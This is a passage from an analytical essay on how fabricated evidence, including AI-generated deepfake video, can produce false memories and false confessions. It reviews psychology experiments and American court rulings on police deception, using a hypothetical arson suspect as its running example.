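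Wade and colleagues, including both researchers from the 2005 experiment, then gave 53 people both kinds of evidence, varying which came first. Those who read the description first were more likely to report false images or memories by the end than those who saw the photograph first. The researchers think the first piece of evidence anchors how people interpret the second. Unlike in the 2005 experiment, the description did not produce more false reports than the photograph at the first interview, when each person had seen only one kind of evidence. Nobody reported anything false until they had done the imagery exercise.

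Even so, a false recording may be no safer than a spoken lie. The balloon photographs placed a child in a strange scene full of details that could look wrong. Nash and Wade's clips, which did strengthen belief, were real footage with only one symbol changed.

A genuine photograph can strengthen a false story as well. Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past* describes a study in which people read a false account of putting Slime, a green toy goo, in a teacher's desk. Slightly fewer than half came to "remember" doing it, compared with more than 70% of those who also saw a real photograph of their school class. The photo was not evidence of the prank, but it presumably helped people imagine it by giving them faces and a classroom to picture. A real photograph of the neighbour's drive might do the same for Daniel.

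The usual rate of false memories in studies of this kind is well below these peaks. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, published a calculation covering 560 participants in ten studies. About a third had false memories, and only half of those, or 17% of all participants, had complete ones.

### The dispute over false memories of crime

A 2015 experiment by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter seemed to extend these findings to serious wrongdoing. They falsely told Canadian students that, according to the students' parents, they had committed a theft or an assault in early adolescence that brought them into contact with the police. Over three interviews, the interviewer mixed in real details from the parents, such as the name of a friend, used imagery exercises, and said that most people could remember if they tried hard enough. Shaw and Porter classified 70% of these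 students (21 of 30) as having a false memory of the crime. The rate was about as high for false events that involved no crime, which would suggest that the seriousness of an event offers little protection against false memories.

Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek challenged the figure in 2018. They argued that the scoring had mixed people who remembered the crime with people who only believed they had committed it and were speculating about how it might have happened. When they rescored the reports with criteria that separated belief from memory, the rate of false memories fell to about 30% or slightly less. Shaw replied that the two sides were using different definitions, and that researchers have no agreed way to tell from what people say whether they have a false memory.

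The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the word "memory". Somebody who says "I guess I must have hit her" has not described a recollection, and earlier studies had counted such statements separately. But the distinction matters less for a confession. Michael Crowe had no memory of killing his sister and confessed anyway, and a detective who hears a suspect speculating in detail is unlikely to ask whether the suspect remembers the act or only believes it happened. Under either scoring method, a good share of the students accepted within three interviews that they had committed a crime.

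The experiment is a weaker guide to someone in Daniel's position. The students were thinking about events from years earlier, which they could easily believe they had forgotten, and they had no reason to think their parents would lie. They also risked nothing by admitting to the crime. Daniel is thinking about a particular recent evening, and he has a lot to lose. Tankleff's case is closer to the students' in one respect, because the lie that persuaded him was also about what a parent had said.

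### Images that outlast the correction

If police later admit that the recording was fake, Daniel should stop believing it, but he might still remember doing what it showed. Clark and colleagues tested this possibility. Twenty participants sat opposite a researcher and copied 26 simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, while a camera filmed them both. After each participant had left, the researcher filmed himself doing two more actions and combined this with footage of the participant sitting and watching. The doctored clips showed participants only watching the extra actions, but because they had copied every action they watched, they could infer that they had copied these too.

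Two days later, the participants watched a three-minute sequence containing the two fakes. They rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed they had performed various actions and how strongly they remembered doing so. About four hours after that, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked for the ratings again.

| Type of action | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
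|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Suggested by a fake clip | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor suggested | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After the correction, belief in the fake actions fell to the same level as for actions that were neither performed nor suggested. Memory also fell, but stayed reliably higher than for those actions. The memory rating was at least three points above the belief rating for a quarter of the fake actions, compared with 5% of the real actions and 2.5% of those neither performed nor suggested.

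Clark and colleagues call these leftover memories vivid, which seems too strong. Participants' ratings of qualities such as visual detail and the sense of reliving the event did not differ reliably between the fake actions and actions nobody had suggested. The study was also small, 18 of the 20 participants were women, and the researchers didn't check whether the images faded after that day. But something similar happens outside the laboratory. The same paper describes a survey of 1,593 undergraduates in which nearly a quarter had a memory of an event they no longer believed had happened, most often because somebody had told them it hadn't.

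Learning of the deception may not undo all of its effects on a suspect. Daniel could be certain that he never set the fire and still see himself on the drive when he thinks about it. Two of the Nebraska suspects kept their false memories even after DNA had cleared them, though they had been subjected to far more than a three-minute video.

### When belief is likelier

Most of the known risk factors come from research on false confessions in general, and it is often unclear whether a factor makes people believe they are guilty or only makes them more willing to sign a confession. Sleep loss, for example, seems bound to make it harder to judge where an image came from, but the overnight experiment with the computer crash measured whether people signed, not what they believed. Isolation could do both, because it cuts suspects off from anyone who could tell them that the story is absurd and gives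 them a strong reason to say whatever will end the isolation.

The most extreme example of isolation comes from Iceland, where six people went to prison in connection with the disappearance of two men in 1974. Police had no bodies and no forensic evidence. They held one of the six, Gudjón Skarphedinsson, in solitary confinement for 412 days and questioned him for 160 hours. Gudjonsson, who was a detective in Reykjavík at the time and later helped to reopen the case, reports that investigators persuaded Skarphedinsson that he was involved, but that even under this pressure he never had any memory of it. Iceland's Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the five men in the group in 2018.

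Alcohol and drugs can make a suspect more likely to accept a false account in two ways. If he was intoxicated on the night of the crime, he has a reason to expect a gap in his memory. If he is intoxicated or in withdrawal during questioning, he is less able to think about what the detective is telling him. Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff, angrily denied involvement while officers challenged him more than 300 times during the interviews. He began to give way when he accepted that he had been "stoned" that night and that this could have affected his memory. He then accepted that he might have been at the scene.

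Young people and people who are suggestible by temperament are at greater risk, but suggestibility also depends on who is asking. One expert found that Engin Raghip, convicted in London in the 1980s, had average suggestibility, but Gudjonsson later found it abnormally high. The results differed because Raghip had been suspicious of the first expert and annoyed by him. Gudjonsson's research on how suspicion and anger affect suggestibility contributed to Raghip's successful appeal in 1991. So a suspect who dislikes the detective has some protection against what the detective says, though probably less against a recording. Tankleff, by contrast, said that he had been brought up to trust the police.

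The nature of the act probably matters most. Gudjonsson notes that the more serious the alleged offence, the higher the threshold for accepting it as plausible. People think they would remember a killing, and they have a settled view of whether they could commit one. Experimenters have found the same with events that are merely odd. False memory rates in the studies Wade and colleagues reviewed ranged from 0% to 81%, and the 0% came from a plausibility experiment in which the false event was a childhood enema.

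The threshold varies, though. Reilly, Miller and Tankleff all came to doubt themselves over murder, and each had an explanation for why he might not remember it. The only such explanation the detective can offer Daniel is that he had drunk three beers. Unless the detective can persuade him that three beers were enough to make him forget a walk up the drive and a burning garage, Daniel is more likely to sign a confession he knows is false than to believe it.

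## What AI-generated images and video do to belief and memory

Researchers have shown AI-made images and video to several thousand volunteers and measured what they believed or remembered afterwards. None of the volunteers were accused of anything, so we can only infer what the results mean for Daniel. The results also seem to disagree. In one experiment AI video doubled the number of false recollections, while in several others a deepfake had little more effect than a few sentences of text.

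### Edited pictures of scenes people had just seen

The doubling comes from *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including political leaders shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. After two minutes of Pac-Man, the participants looked at a second set of pictures, which differed between four groups of about 50.

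One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 with an AI tool, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second videos generated by a second AI tool, one group's from the original photographs and the other's from the altered ones. The researchers then asked everyone questions about the original photographs, such as whether a bride had been smiling, and counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

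| Second set of pictures | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Altered photographs | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos made from altered photographs | 4.64 | 5.41 |

The last group had 2.05 times as many false memories as the first. Most of the increase came from altering the pictures. Turning the altered pictures into video added just under one false memory per person, and the researchers don't list that difference among the statistically reliable ones. Video did reliably reduce correct answers, and it made people more confident in their wrong ones.

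The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first group saw the correct pictures twice and would presumably have made more mistakes after seeing them only once. The experiment also had no group that only read a false description of the altered details, so it can't show whether pictures mislead people more than words do.

All the groups saw a label describing the second set as AI-enhanced, but the altered pictures still misled people. This is weak evidence about warnings in general, because "enhanced" suggests changes like brighter colours rather than the addition of an army truck. People who were more familiar with AI filters, or more sceptical of the media and institutions, did not do reliably better.

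The experiment most closely resembles the forgery in which AI turns Daniel's carrier bag into a petrol can, because he may have paid no more attention to the bag than the volunteers did to the bride's expression.

### Invented scandals and films that nobody made

The main comparisons of deepfakes with text come from a group at University College Cork in Ireland that includes the psychologist Gillian Murphy. In the first, *Deepfake false memories* (2022), Murphy and Flynn gave 682 people fake news stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Participants rated the videos convincing, and some reported remembering the invented events. But the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the text or the photographs.

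In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) had 436 people read short descriptions of remakes of well-known films. Some of the remakes did not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. For half of the films, participants also watched a clip. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes made by YouTube and Reddit users.

| Invented remake | Remembered after a deepfake clip | Remembered after text alone |
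|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. The researchers counted any claim to have seen the remake, seen clips of it, or heard of it as a memory. This broad definition should have favoured the deepfakes, since someone who had just watched a clip in the survey could truthfully say so, but the deepfakes still had no advantage.

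Both studies used early deepfakes. On average, viewers in the film study rated how convincing the clips were at between 50 and 72 out of 100. Later, in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested what an amateur could make by asking a first-year undergraduate to produce deepfakes of Irish politicians quickly, using easily available online tools. They then gave 443 people an invented scandal as text, synthetic audio or video. The deepfakes planted false memories, but again they were not consistently more effective than text.

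*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented scandal after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better-quality deepfake from a paid service. If the groups were of similar size, the gap between 6% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance. But Hedrih doesn't give separate rates for the two invented stories, and puts the largest drop in willingness to vote for a politician at 31%, while the abstract of the original study gives "up to 20%". The other figures therefore need some caution too.

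The better result with the paid service is a reason not to treat the earlier findings as settled. Perhaps good deepfakes work better than text and poor ones don't. But in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and an actor, and their deepfakes were still only about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. They compared whether people believed the fakes, not whether people would later remember the events.

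### Why the results differ

The experiments asked people about different things. The volunteers who looked at photographs had real but weak memories of them, having seen each for about five seconds. The altered photographs were nearly identical to the originals, so the volunteers could easily confuse the two a few minutes later. This is a source-monitoring error, a mistake about where a memory came from, and it happened without any persuasion.

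The Irish volunteers had no memory of the event for a fake to alter. They had to decide whether they had come across a scandal or a film remake before, and most people have forgotten many scandals and remakes. A written account works nearly as well as a video here, because reading that a minister said something outrageous gives people most of the information they would get from watching him say it.

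The doctored balloon photograph produced fewer false memories than a written description did (50% against 80%), perhaps because it left people less to imagine. Murphy and her co-authors on the film study think deepfakes may have the same limitation.

An accusation about a person's own recent conduct differs from the earlier cases. Daniel's memory of the evening contradicts the video, and believing the video would have serious consequences for him. Nash and Wade's doctored gambling clips are still the closest evidence, and they are consistent with both sets of results, since showing a clip made a much bigger difference when the accusation was harder to believe.

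One way to reconcile these results is that a video adds most when the bare claim is hard to accept but the person's memory isn't firm enough to refute it. None of these experiments tested that conjecture. If it is right, a video would have little extra effect on a suspect who was drunk and already half convinced, or on one who spent the evening at home with his mother, and would be most dangerous for people between these extremes.

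### Knowing that a video is fake

Daniel might be better protected than the gambling students were because he has heard of deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested something much stronger than general awareness by telling people that the particular video they were about to watch was fake.

Their first two experiments used a one-minute video that seemed to show a fictional local official, John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. In one version an actor played Carter, and in the other the researchers swapped in a different actor's face. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating words. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and the researchers made the fake version with generative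 AI trained on a three-minute recording of an actor.

Some participants saw a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others saw a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning. The table gives the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
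|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: bribe, deepfake | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| Experiment 2: bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Experiment 2: bribe, real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Experiment 3: eating meat, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 3: eating meat, real recording | 83% | not tested | 79% |

In the control groups, which couldn't hear the confession, the figure was 10% to 12%. The specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the people who received it before a deepfake (84 of 159 across the three experiments) still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had seen a warning and said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. About half of those people also relied on it.

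This result is strange, since a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. Carter exists only in the story that participants were given, and the video is fake within that story. People who watch a crime film know that it is made up and still say that the character did it, and participants may have answered in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this explanation would make the result less alarming. They can't rule it out, although they found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations. That is only mild reassurance, because somebody who wrote "He admitted that he took the money" could have been treating the video as evidence or just describing what happens in it.

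A second pair of experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had much larger samples. In each, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, and most also watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was likely a deepfake reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but participants who saw it still thought him guiltier than those who had read only the briefing.

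In the second experiment, the team also tried to discredit the witness by having a voiceover introduce her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation and the warning together cut the effect of the deepfake by only about half. Two of the researchers were Clark and Lewandowsky, and the scenario was again fictional, so the study is not a fully independent check. The comparison group never heard the politician accused, so a written accusation might have left just as much suspicion.

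Spearing and colleagues think that a correction can leave a gap in people's understanding of what happened, and that people keep filling it with the false story because they have no other. Daniel is better off than a stranger judging the case, because he at least knows where he was. The finding applies more directly to the people around him. If the detective shows Daniel's girlfriend the clip and later admits that it was fake, she may still wonder about him.

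It also bears on Daniel's decision to sign. Even if he recognises the clip as a forgery at once, he has to guess what a jury would make of it, and nearly nine in ten people who saw Clark and Lewandowsky's fakes without a warning relied on them. If he also expects that calling it a fake would win over only half of the doubters, signing could look sensible to him even with his memory intact. These figures come from online volunteers who spent a few minutes on a made-up case, and a trial would be very different, but Daniel has no way of knowing that his odds there would be better.

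### Real video that people doubt

The same warnings made people doubt genuine recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real bribe video a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. The general reminder also lowered ratings of Carter's guilt among people who saw the real video, though it didn't reliably make them think the video was fake.

Other researchers have found doubt spreading in similar ways. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, then showed everyone videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos first doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their judgements. Hedrih reports that in the Irish study of homemade deepfakes, about three-quarters of participants identified the invented story as fake when asked,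 but a third also rejected a true one.

People can exploit this doubt. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement, supposedly from the politician, that either apologised or falsely claimed the clip was a deepfake. The false claim made them more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, and they rated the politician a better leader.

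An apology amounts to confirming that a video is real, so some of that difference may come from the apology and not the lie. But even after seeing a real recording and reading the politician's apology for it, people gave one of the two clips an average rating of 4.09, on a scale where 1 meant not manipulated and 4 meant undecided. The researchers collected these answers in early 2024, mostly from students, so the results may not reflect the wider public. Grohmann and colleagues also describe earlier American experiments by Schiff and colleagues, in which politicians gained little reliable benefit from claiming that a video was fake.

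### Video of yourself

Everyone in these experiments watched somebody else, but for a few months OpenAI's Sora app let anyone record their face and generate videos of themselves doing whatever they asked for. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing for Longreads, interviewed two heavy users who had noticed odd effects.

Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years, made an AI-generated video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said. Elena Piech, who makes virtual reality productions, said she could sense the layout of a futuristic city she had seen herself in. Videos set in her own flat unsettled her most. The video-generating app had reconstructed the flat from the background of her first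 recording.

Elizabeth Loftus, a false-memory researcher and co-author of the photograph experiment, told Requarth that plausibility limits what fabricated images can make people believe. People who saw themselves in a Siberian prison might feel strange, she said, but they would know they had never been there. Piech's reaction to her flat fits this. The limit gives Daniel little protection, because he has probably walked past his neighbour's drive hundreds of times.

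Neither enthusiast believed that the events had happened. Their experience is closer to the mental images that remained after belief faded in the study where volunteers copied simple actions. Two people found by a journalist can't show how common the experience is, or whether vividly imagining the same scenes would have produced it too. Still, they had it despite ordering the videos themselves and knowing exactly how they were made, which is the best protection anyone could have.

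### A doubtful public in a police station

If people increasingly doubt video, some suspects would surely doubt a synthetic clip. Daniel could look at the man with the petrol can and say that anyone can make a clip like this on a phone. Suspects in 2008 were much less likely to think of that.

However, the experiments suggest that the thought often comes late. People who watched the bribe video without any warning rated Carter as probably guilty. When they were then asked whether the video was a deepfake, their answers averaged close to "impossible to say", whether they had seen the real recording or the fake. They had relied on a video they could not be sure was real, though the question itself may have put the doubt in their minds. The general reminder about deepfakes worked because it came before the video. In an interrogation room, only a lawyer has a reason to give Daniel such a reminder,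 and most suspects don't have a lawyer with them.

Custody also stops Daniel from checking his doubts by searching for the original footage, asking the shopkeeper or showing the clip to a friend. If he says the clip is fake, an investigator who already presumes guilt will probably treat this as another denial and cut him off. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, most people who recognised a deepfake said they had spotted something wrong in the video itself, and far fewer mentioned the warning. As the tools improve, fewer suspects will have a visible flaw to point to.

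Logan thinks people commonly believe that police aren't allowed to invent evidence. Someone who believes this can know all about deepfakes and still not suspect one that police show them. Zadorov gave up his suspicion after his cellmate reassured him.

The size of the risk depends heavily on how many suspects would reason this way. A survey to measure this has to ask separately about spoken lies, forged documents and fabricated video, since someone who knows from television that detectives bluff may still assume that they can't fake a recording. It also has to include young and trusting people like Tankleff, who would probably have answered very differently from a man with ten arrests.

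### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people AI-generated video of themselves committing an offence and then asked them to confess to it. Its basic design is easy to describe. Researchers would accuse innocent volunteers of the same misconduct and divide them at random into four groups:

- No evidence: the experimenter makes the accusation and mentions no recording.
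- Told: the experimenter says that a recording exists but doesn't play it.
- Shown, hand-edited: the experimenter plays a clip that someone has doctored with ordinary software.
- Shown, synthetic: the experimenter plays a clip that an AI tool has made.

Comparing the told group with the no-evidence group would measure the harm of the spoken lie. Comparing the hand-edited group with the told group would measure what a forged recording adds, and comparing the synthetic group with the hand-edited group would show whether AI adds anything further. The researchers would need to record signing, belief and memory separately, as Nash and Wade did with their hidden recorder, because a clip might change one without changing the others.

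The accusation would have to be something people would know they hadn't done, such as sharing answers in a test, but that some might still admit to. If everyone signs a confession, as in the gambling studies, or nobody does, as with the broken lamp, the clips can't make a visible difference. Including volunteers who really had cheated would show whether the fakes also discourage guilty people from confessing.

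If the hand-edited and synthetic clips show the same thing, the experiment tests only whether AI makes a more convincing version of it. But AI appeals to forgers mainly because it can produce whole scenes that hand editing can't. A better experiment would include both a small alteration to real footage and an entirely invented scene.

The other difficulty is sample size. In the gambling studies, 37% of students who were only told about a clip fully believed the accusation, compared with 70% of those shown one. An experiment needs only about 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that big. If a synthetic clip raised full belief from 70% to 80%, detecting the increase would take about 290 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 innocent volunteers across all four. This used to be nearly impossible because someone had to doctor a separate clip for every participant,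 but AI tools have made that much less work.

The researchers should also ask volunteers beforehand what they know about deepfakes and whether they think an experimenter would be allowed to fabricate evidence. They should keep suspicious volunteers in the analysis. Earlier studies replaced them, which makes sense for studying people who are fooled, but the proportion who see through the fake is now one of the main things worth knowing.

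An ethics committee would worry about leaving people with false memories of their own misconduct. Murphy and colleagues followed up 300 people after their study of homemade political deepfakes and found no measurable lasting change in beliefs or memories once researchers had explained the deception. Those memories concerned politicians, though, and the effects may last longer for a volunteer who has seen a fake video of himself cheating.

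## How American courts treat lies and forged evidence

If Daniel signs a confession and later says that the police faked the video, his lawyer can ask a judge to suppress the confession, which means keeping it from the jury. The judge will decide whether Daniel confessed voluntarily, not whether he set the fire or, officially, whether the confession is true.

### The voluntariness test

The US Constitution guarantees due process, so prosecutors can't use a confession if the police overbore the suspect's will to get it. Judges decide whether this happened by considering the totality of the circumstances. *State v. Patton* (2003), from the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, lists the usual considerations, including the suspect's age, intelligence, education and previous dealings with the police, how long the police held him, and whether they exhausted or physically punished him.

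The prosecution has to prove that a confession was voluntary, but the standard of proof varies by state. Virginia prosecutors need only show that it was more likely than not voluntary, while those in Massachusetts and New York have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. This difference alone could decide a close case.

Lies have sometimes been enough to make a confession involuntary. In *Lynumn v. Illinois* (1963), police falsely told a woman that she would lose her children and her government benefits unless she cooperated. In *Spano v. New York* (1959), an officer who was the suspect's childhood friend falsely told him that his phone call had put the officer's job at risk. The Supreme Court rejected both confessions, but neither lie was about evidence.

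The leading ruling on lies about evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). Frazier and a man named Rawls were jointly charged with murder. Frazier was reluctant to talk, so an officer falsely told him that Rawls had confessed. Frazier began to tell his story, then said he thought he had better get a lawyer. The officer replied that Frazier couldn't be in any more trouble than he already was, and Frazier confessed in full.

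The Court allowed the confession and addressed the lie in one sentence, writing that the misrepresentation was, "while relevant, insufficient in our view to make this otherwise voluntary confession inadmissible." It did not explain how a false claim about evidence affects a suspect, whether innocent or guilty. Logan reads the decision as assuming that an innocent person would not confess falsely. Most of the research that challenges this assumption came later. The ruling concerned a single spoken lie, so later courts have had to infer how it applies to forged evidence.

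*Colorado v. Connelly* (1986) narrowed the test. Francis Connelly walked up to a Denver police officer and confessed to a murder. A psychiatrist later testified that Connelly was psychotic and believed the voice of God had told him to confess or kill himself. The Supreme Court held that a confession is involuntary under the due process clause only if the police acted coercively. The police had not coerced Connelly, so the Constitution did not keep his confession out, however unreliable it was. The Court left reliability to the states' ordinary rules of evidence.

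Under the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling in *Rogers v. Richmond*, courts must exclude a coerced confession even if other evidence shows that it is true. The New York Court of Appeals quoted that ruling in *People v Thomas* (2014).

The voluntariness test fits forged evidence poorly, because the experiments mostly show a risk that confessions will be unreliable. If Daniel knows he is innocent and signs because his case looks hopeless, he can say that the police left him no real choice. But if he has come to believe the video, he may tell the judge that he confessed because he thought he was guilty, which sounds voluntary. In Nash and Wade's gambling studies, showing people a fake video instead of describing it had its clearest effect on whether they believed they were guilty, which the test barely addresses.

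Martin Tankleff's confession also passed the test. According to Healy's 2024 law review article *Designed Deceit*, New York's courts upheld his conviction, and a federal appeals court found in 1998, ten years before his exoneration, that he had confessed voluntarily.

### Where judges drew a line at forged items

Police in Florida suspected Paul Cayward, 19, of sexually assaulting and smothering his five-year-old niece, but thought they had too little evidence to charge him. With the knowledge of the state attorney's office, they typed two fake laboratory reports identifying semen on the girl's underwear as his, one on a state agency's stationery and one on a private testing company's. Cayward came in voluntarily and waived his rights, and officers showed him the reports during an interview of about two hours. When he asked at the end what would happen next, an investigator said that the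 case was going to a grand jury and indicated that the state would seek the death penalty. Cayward then confessed.

The trial judge suppressed everything Cayward said after the officers first showed him the forged reports or described them. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), a Florida District Court of Appeal agreed. The judges accepted that police may lie aloud, and admitted that it was difficult to distinguish forged documents from spoken lies "purely on legal grounds". They believed that no American court had faced the question before. Even so, they drew what they hoped would be a "bright line", under which manufacturing false documents violates due process regardless of the other circumstances. They asked Florida's Supreme Court to settle the question, but it dismissed the review, so the ruling remains that of an intermediate court.

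A New Jersey court adopted a similar rule in 2003, in a case about a fabricated recording. Camden police had arrested Ronald Patton over the shooting of Gloria Deen Hoke. They held him for 19 hours before questioning him about it, and used the time to tape a fake interview in which a sergeant posed as a drug dealer who had seen Patton shoot her. The officers first told Patton that they had an eyewitness, and he did not respond. They then played him the tape. He asked who the speaker was and confessed, less than an hour after the questioning began.

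This is one man's reaction, and he may have been guilty. Still, it is a rare case in which officers told a suspect about evidence before showing him any, and he responded only to the tape. Cayward had already seen the forged reports in his case, but he confessed only when he heard about the death penalty.

The judge at Patton's trial called the tape "an astute decision by experienced investigators" and was certain that no such tactic would make an innocent person confess. Prosecutors then played it to the jury to show that the confession was voluntary. Everyone in court knew that the tape was fake, but to fool Patton it had to include some truth, so it mentioned a real restraining order involving another woman. If Patton's lawyer had asked an investigator about the order, a truthful answer would have confirmed it. The appeals judges wrote that the tape had also given the jury a "road map"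 of the prosecution's case, based on hearsay that nobody could properly challenge. They ordered a new trial without the confession.

Their holding covered fabricated evidence that prosecutors later use at trial, which left open what happens when a forgery never reaches a jury. The same court, the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, addressed that question in *State of New Jersey v. Tatiana Chirokovskcic* (2004). A housekeeper's employer had been beaten to death, and a real test of DNA inside a bloodstained glove could not rule the housekeeper out. A detective wrote in a report that the DNA was hers, and that it and the victim's blood had got onto the glove at about 5 a.m. on 30 August 2001, a time he had invented. He testified that he wanted something most people would take for "irrefutable scientific proof".

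Chirokovskcic never admitted the killing, but she said she had been in the house on that date, had found the body and had touched it while wearing the gloves. She may have been guilty and adjusting her story, or innocent and trying to account for the report. The judges upheld an order suppressing her statements, although no jury had seen the forged report.

In both New Jersey cases the judges relied on the Reid technique manual, the main American interrogation manual. It advises investigators not to prepare false documents that seem to come from an official source, such as a crime laboratory, in case they end up in court. In 2004 the judges took this as a condemnation of all fabricated tangible evidence. That reading is too broad, because the manual also recommends bringing in props such as videotapes and bags of hair to imply evidence that doesn't exist. A clip that seems to come from a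 shop's camera has no official source, so the manual's advice wouldn't clearly cover Daniel's video.

Texas's highest criminal court reached a similar result without relying on due process. In *Wilson v. State* (2010), it excluded a confession that a detective had obtained with a forged laboratory report. The detective had broken a state criminal law by making the report, and another Texas law excludes evidence that officers obtain illegally.

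### Where judges treated a forgery as one more lie

Kevin Bessey went to a Nevada police station voluntarily after a 14-year-old girl accused him of sexual assault. He denied it at first. An officer then asked how his semen had got onto a couch in the apartment where she said the assault had happened, and showed him a fake laboratory report, although the real test had found none. Bessey then made incriminating statements.

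In the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996), Justice Shearing wrote that Bessey had made his statements to police voluntarily. The opinion follows a distinction that Hawaii's highest court drew in 1993. An intrinsic lie concerns the facts of the alleged crime, such as a false claim about fingerprints, and judges weigh it with the other circumstances when deciding whether a confession was voluntary. An extrinsic lie concerns something outside those facts, such as a threat to the suspect's children, a promise of treatment instead of prison, or an assurance of divine salvation. An extrinsic lie that is likely to produce a confession regardless of guilt automatically makes the confession inadmissible.

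The reasoning is that a lie about evidence leaves the suspect considering only his own guilt and the strength of the case against him. But an innocent person considers the strength of the case too. Daniel's choice between denying the fire and signing depended almost entirely on how likely he thought a conviction was, and an intrinsic lie changed that estimate.

Shearing called Florida's line between a spoken lie and a written one "a distinction without a real difference." In Shearing's view, judges should decide whether the deception, whatever its form, would have induced a false confession. Shearing found nothing about Bessey's document that would have done so, but cited no research on the point. That same year, Kassin and Kiechel published their computer-crash experiment, which suggested that false evidence can induce false confessions.

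*Bessey* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The court had already decided that Bessey had used the wrong procedure, so it did not need to rule on the forged report. Only one of Shearing's four colleagues joined the reasoning, another agreed only with the result, and two dissented. The dissenters would have let police lie aloud but not use "falsified lab tests, witness statements, or doctored photographs". They also pointed out that the police seemed to have no sample of Bessey's DNA for comparison, so a better-informed suspect would have known that the report was fake.

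A year later, the Court of Appeals of Virginia also rejected a bright-line rule in *Charles Aaron Arthur v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (1997). Norfolk police suspected Arthur, who was serving in the Navy, of beating his girlfriend to death, but their lab results did not implicate him. They prepared "dummy" reports that his fingerprint was on a cigarette lighter and his hair was in a drop of blood, and left them where he could read parts of them. Arthur still denied killing her. A detective then told him that the police believed he had loved her and had not meant to kill her, and that her family wanted to know why she had died. Arthur confessed in tears and, alone in the room, wrote to her parents to ask for forgiveness.

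The judges found the confession voluntary. Arthur was of normal intelligence, had heard his rights several times, and had left earlier interviews without incriminating himself. Nobody had threatened him or deprived him of food. The judges also gave weight to the fact that he had not confessed right after seeing the forged reports.

Other courts have reasoned similarly about delay. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division describes a South Carolina case in which officers drew a suspect through a one-way mirror and passed off the drawing as a sketch from an eyewitness's description. The drawing is probably the closest older equivalent to a synthetic picture of Daniel. South Carolina's Supreme Court called the officers' actions "reprehensible" but allowed the confession because the suspect did not confess until an hour and a half later.

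A delay between seeing a forgery and confessing is weak evidence that the forgery had no effect. Peter Reilly took hours to go from doubt to a detailed confession, and in the Warwick experiments fakes had more effect after a short delay. A suspect who confesses two hours later may have spent the time trying to reconcile the evidence with what he remembers, whereas one who confesses immediately may just have realised that he's caught.

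### Lies in combination

A Massachusetts case resembles Daniel's in several ways. Valerio DiGiambattista had moved out of a run-down rented house a few days before somebody set it on fire, and a month later he went voluntarily with officers to a fire station. He said he had not been at the house on the night of the fire. A trooper then carried in two videotapes and a folder padded with blank paper and newspaper clippings. One tape was blank but labeled with the name of the landlord's construction company. Another trooper asked DiGiambattista whether there was any reason he would appear on an insurance company's surveillance tape.

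DiGiambattista still denied it. The officers told him that nobody had been hurt, that they could understand his anger at the landlord, and that stress and drink explain a lot of mistakes. They also mentioned counselling. He began to nod and then confessed.

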